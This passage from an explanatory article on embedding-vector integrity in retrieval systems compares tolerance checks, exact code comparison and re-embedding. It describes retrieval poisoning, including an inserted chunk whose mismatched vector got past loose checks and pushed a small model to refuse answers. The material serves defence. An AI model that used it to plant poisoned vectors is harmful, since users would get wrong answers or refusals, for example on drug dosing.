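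| 4-bit storage | 5.8–9.6° |
| Product quantisation | 23–40° |
| One bit per number | 41–47° |
| 8-bit calculation on a CPU | About 25° at the cut-off |

The last row concerns the calculation, not storage. The researchers set the cut-off so that about 99.9% of honest vectors would pass. Lower precision doesn't always cause such a large difference. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang and Tallent, 2025) compared full precision with two 16-bit formats. If the vectors had length 1, the reported distances correspond to angles of about 0.03 and 0.36 degrees.

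An audit of an 8-bit store therefore has to accept a difference slightly larger than the 0.3 degrees estimated for a one-word edit, so it could easily accept a vector computed before a dose in the text was corrected. A one-word edit may change the vectors of real models by more than this estimate, in which case the audit would catch some of these outdated vectors. With a tolerance of 23 to 40 degrees, an audit could accept the old vector of a heavily rewritten chunk.

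### What a tolerance leaves exposed

In November 2026, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis published a rule for judging a tolerance by its effect on search results. For each test question, let θ_right be the angle between the question's vector and the right chunk, and θ_rival the angle to the nearest wrong chunk. The right chunk's lead is

$$m = \theta_{\text{rival}} - \theta_{\text{right}}$$

If a check accepts any stored vector within an angle α of the recomputed one, the rival's stored vector may be up to α closer to the question than it should be. A lead of at least α survives an error of that size, but a smaller lead may not. With a minimum cosine of τ, the share of exposed questions is therefore

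$$E(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[m_i < \arccos \tau\big]$$

Here n is the number of questions for which the right chunk ranks first when all vectors are correct. Each term in the sum is 1 if the lead is smaller than the tolerated angle and 0 otherwise.

The table applies the rule to three questions, using invented angles. A minimum cosine of 0.999 allows an angle of up to about 2.6 degrees, and a minimum of 0.99 allows up to about 8.1 degrees.

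| Question | Right chunk | Nearest rival | Lead | Exposed at 0.999 | Exposed at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the daily dose of quorbine? | 35° | 36° | 1° | Yes | Yes |
| Who must not take quorbine? | 38° | 43° | 5° | No | Yes |
| When does the pharmacy open? | 30° | 50° | 20° | No | No |

So one question in three is exposed at 0.999, and two in three at 0.99. The rule allows for an error in only one vector. If the right chunk's vector could also be wrong, its lead would have to be at least twice the tolerated angle.

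The researchers applied the rule to thousands of questions about Wikipedia passages, using two embedding models, BGE-M3 and the smaller MiniLM.

| Minimum cosine | Angle | Exposed, BGE-M3 | Exposed, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 (processor noise) | 0.04° | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 74.9% | 54.7% |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 99.6% | 91.9% |
| 0.904 (8-bit calculation) | 25.3° | 100% | 98.4% |

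The percentages are high because the leads are small, with medians of 5.2 degrees for BGE-M3 and 7.4 degrees for MiniLM. Even a cosine of 0.999 allows a shift of half BGE-M3's median lead. The researchers measured the 0.904 cut-off only for MiniLM, so its result for BGE-M3 shows what would happen at the same angle and does not establish a suitable cut-off for that model.

These figures describe the worst case. They exclude questions for which the right passage already failed to rank first (22% of the total for BGE-M3 and 30% for MiniLM), and they assume that the wrong vector suits the question's exact wording. When it suited only other questions about the same passage, exposure at 0.999 fell to 4.5% for BGE-M3 and 2.3% for MiniLM. The rule agreed exactly with a simulation on a smaller set of questions, which mainly confirms the arithmetic.

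Even with a tolerance as small as processor noise, the order of results could still change for up to 5.5% of questions in one of the five collections the researchers tested. Most of those cases involved two identical documents, so swapping them does no harm. Without exact duplicates, the highest figure was 1.2%. Near-duplicates could matter more in a dosing manual, where two passages may differ only in whether the dose is for adults or children.

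An operator can use correct vectors and a log of real questions to calculate how exposed a particular corpus is. If nobody has marked the right chunk for each question, the gap between the scores of the first and second results is a rough substitute.

### Compressed databases and a test on a small computer

With the tolerances compressed storage needs, the rule gives an exposure of 2 to 15% for 8-bit storage and 55 to 89% for 4-bit storage. For product quantisation the exposure is at least 99.7%, so a tolerance check protects almost nothing.

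Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also tested altered entries in a product-quantised index of 57,638 financial documents, built with the widely used search library FAISS. All 60 altered entries passed the tolerance check, and the wrong document ranked first for 25% of the 60 target questions (95% interval 16 to 37%). That rate is well below the rule's figure of 100%, probably in part because the rule's figure is for the nearest rival, while the test used documents that had ranked between 11th and 60th.

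To measure the effect on answers, the researchers ran a small language model on a Raspberry Pi 5 and asked it 100 questions. They added one chunk whose text said that the requested information was not in the collection, and whose stored vector did not match that text.

| Vector check | Unwanted chunk in the top three | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added chunk | – | 75% | 13% |
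| Minimum cosine 0.999 | 2% | 74% | 13% |
| Minimum cosine 0.904 | 94% | 39% | 50% |

The strict check worked much better here than one might expect from the earlier 17 to 25%. Getting one off-topic chunk into the results is harder than swapping two chunks that were already close. With the looser check, the correct passages and their vectors were still intact, and the model failed mainly by refusing. An operator who saw only the refusals might look for missing documents and find none.

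Both researchers work for securagen.ai, which funded the study and develops commercial software in this area. They released the code and data, so others can check the results, but the experiments cover only two embedding models and English text.

### Using one's own vectors

The simplest remedy is to ignore the publisher's vectors. The recipient first checks the signature on the text, then embeds every chunk with a trusted copy of the model and builds the search index from the results. Since the publisher's vectors are not used, the recipient does not have to decide how much they may differ from the recomputed ones.

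How long checking takes depends mostly on the embedding model. An Apple M2 laptop embedded the 57,638 financial documents with MiniLM in 106 seconds on its graphics processor (GPU), but needed 462 seconds for 5,000 of them with BGE-M3. At these rates, 100,000 similar chunks would take about three minutes with MiniLM and just over two and a half hours with BGE-M3. The Raspberry Pi took 73 seconds to embed 1,745 short passages with MiniLM. The language model generated text 23 to 31% more slowly when the Pi was also checking eight chunks a second.

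A cheap accelerator chip removes most of that overhead. In *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) added one, the Hailo-8L, to the same kind of computer. The chip embedded the 1,745 passages in 3.4 seconds, and checking eight chunks a second slowed the language model by only 1.3%.

The chip calculates with 8-bit numbers, and its vectors were typically about 23 degrees from the full-precision ones. This hardly affected search when all the vectors came from the chip, with the right passage in the top three for 85% of questions, compared with 87% at full precision. But a check of the chip's vectors against full-precision ones would have to tolerate about 38 degrees, which would leave essentially every question exposed. The chip is therefore useful for replacing supplied vectors, but not for checking them with a tolerance.

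If a recipient silently replaces the supplied vectors with recomputed ones, nobody learns whether the supplied ones were wrong. To find out, the recipient has to compare the two sets before discarding the supplied one, and an exact comparison works only if both calculations produce the same bits from the same text.

In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) shows how narrow that condition can be. He embedded 337 documents about blood glucose meters. The vectors were identical in every rerun, even on another machine with the same GPU model. On a different GPU model, every document's vector changed, but only in the last digits. When he switched to an embedding server whose results could depend on other requests being processed at the same time, almost all the vectors changed between runs. Wang and Tallent found perfect agreement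 for three models over five runs, but each comparison used a single configuration.

The Hailo chip gave identical results across repeated runs and three batch sizes. The tests covered only one chip, so it isn't clear that a publisher with another chip of the same model would get the same bits. For now, the result supports comparing a device's vectors with ones that the same device computed earlier, for example after restoring a backup.

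If the recorded configurations differ, for example in software version, the two sets of vectors aren't comparable. If the configurations match but the vectors differ, the researchers recommend keeping the affected chunks out of the index and investigating. The cause could be tampering or a storage fault. They advise against allowing small differences, since that would bring back the exposure the exact check was meant to remove.

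### Comparing compressed codes

A compressed database stores whole-number codes, which are easier to compare exactly than the original vectors. Suppose a database rounds each number to the nearest hundredth and stores 0.1234 as code 12. The checker embeds the text again and gets 0.1234 or a number extremely close to it, which should round to code 12. If the database contains 13, the stored code is wrong.

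Rounding noise can change a code only when the number is near a boundary between two codes. If the checker's own result is 0.1249999, a tiny difference on the publisher's machine could have pushed it past 0.125 and produced code 13, so the checker accepts either 12 or 13 for that number. Whether a number counts as ambiguous depends only on the checker's result, so the publisher can't declare it ambiguous. After accepting the vector, the checker replaces all the publisher's codes with its own, so the publisher can't influence even the ambiguous ones.

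Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found that, with 8-bit storage and no allowance for noise, about 99% of unaltered MiniLM vectors and 91% of unaltered BGE-M3 vectors exactly matched the expected codes. An allowance of 0.0000003 for MiniLM and 0.000003 for BGE-M3 was enough to accept every unaltered vector in their samples. They tested both models on an NVIDIA GPU, an x86 processor and both processors of an Apple M2 laptop, and also tested MiniLM on a Raspberry Pi. These measured values may not hold for other setups, so an operator should recalibrate after changing the model, software or hardware.

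This method works especially well with product quantisation, which makes a tolerance check almost useless. The codes are so coarse that noise rarely changes them, and those of at least 99.995% of unaltered vectors matched exactly. In the FAISS test, the method detected and corrected all 60 altered entries.

Comparing codes should also catch many outdated vectors that a tolerance check would accept. In a vector of 384 numbers with length 1, a typical number is about 0.05, so one 8-bit step is roughly 0.001. By the dilution estimate, a one-word edit moves the vector by 0.005, which is about 0.00026 per number when spread over all 384. This is about a quarter of a step, enough to change dozens of codes. Product quantisation might give the old and new vectors the same codes, but the mismatch would then have no effect on retrieval because the database would store both vectors identically.

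The check takes about as much computation as embedding the corpus again, so an operator would normally run it when new vectors arrive or as a background audit. The codebook has to come from a trusted source, because a dishonest publisher who supplied both the codes and the codebook could make them agree. Matching codes show that the vector fits the text, but the text itself could still be wrong.

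The tests also used flat indexes, which compare a question with every stored vector. Large databases often use a graph instead, following links from one vector to its neighbours. A missing link can hide a chunk whose text and vector are both correct, and the text alone doesn't determine which links should exist. Suzuki found that one common graph library, at its default settings, gave repeatable results only when a single thread added the vectors in a fixed order. An operator can rebuild the graph from verified vectors, then run a sample of questions through both the graph and an exhaustive search to see whether the graph misses chunks that the exhaustive search finds.
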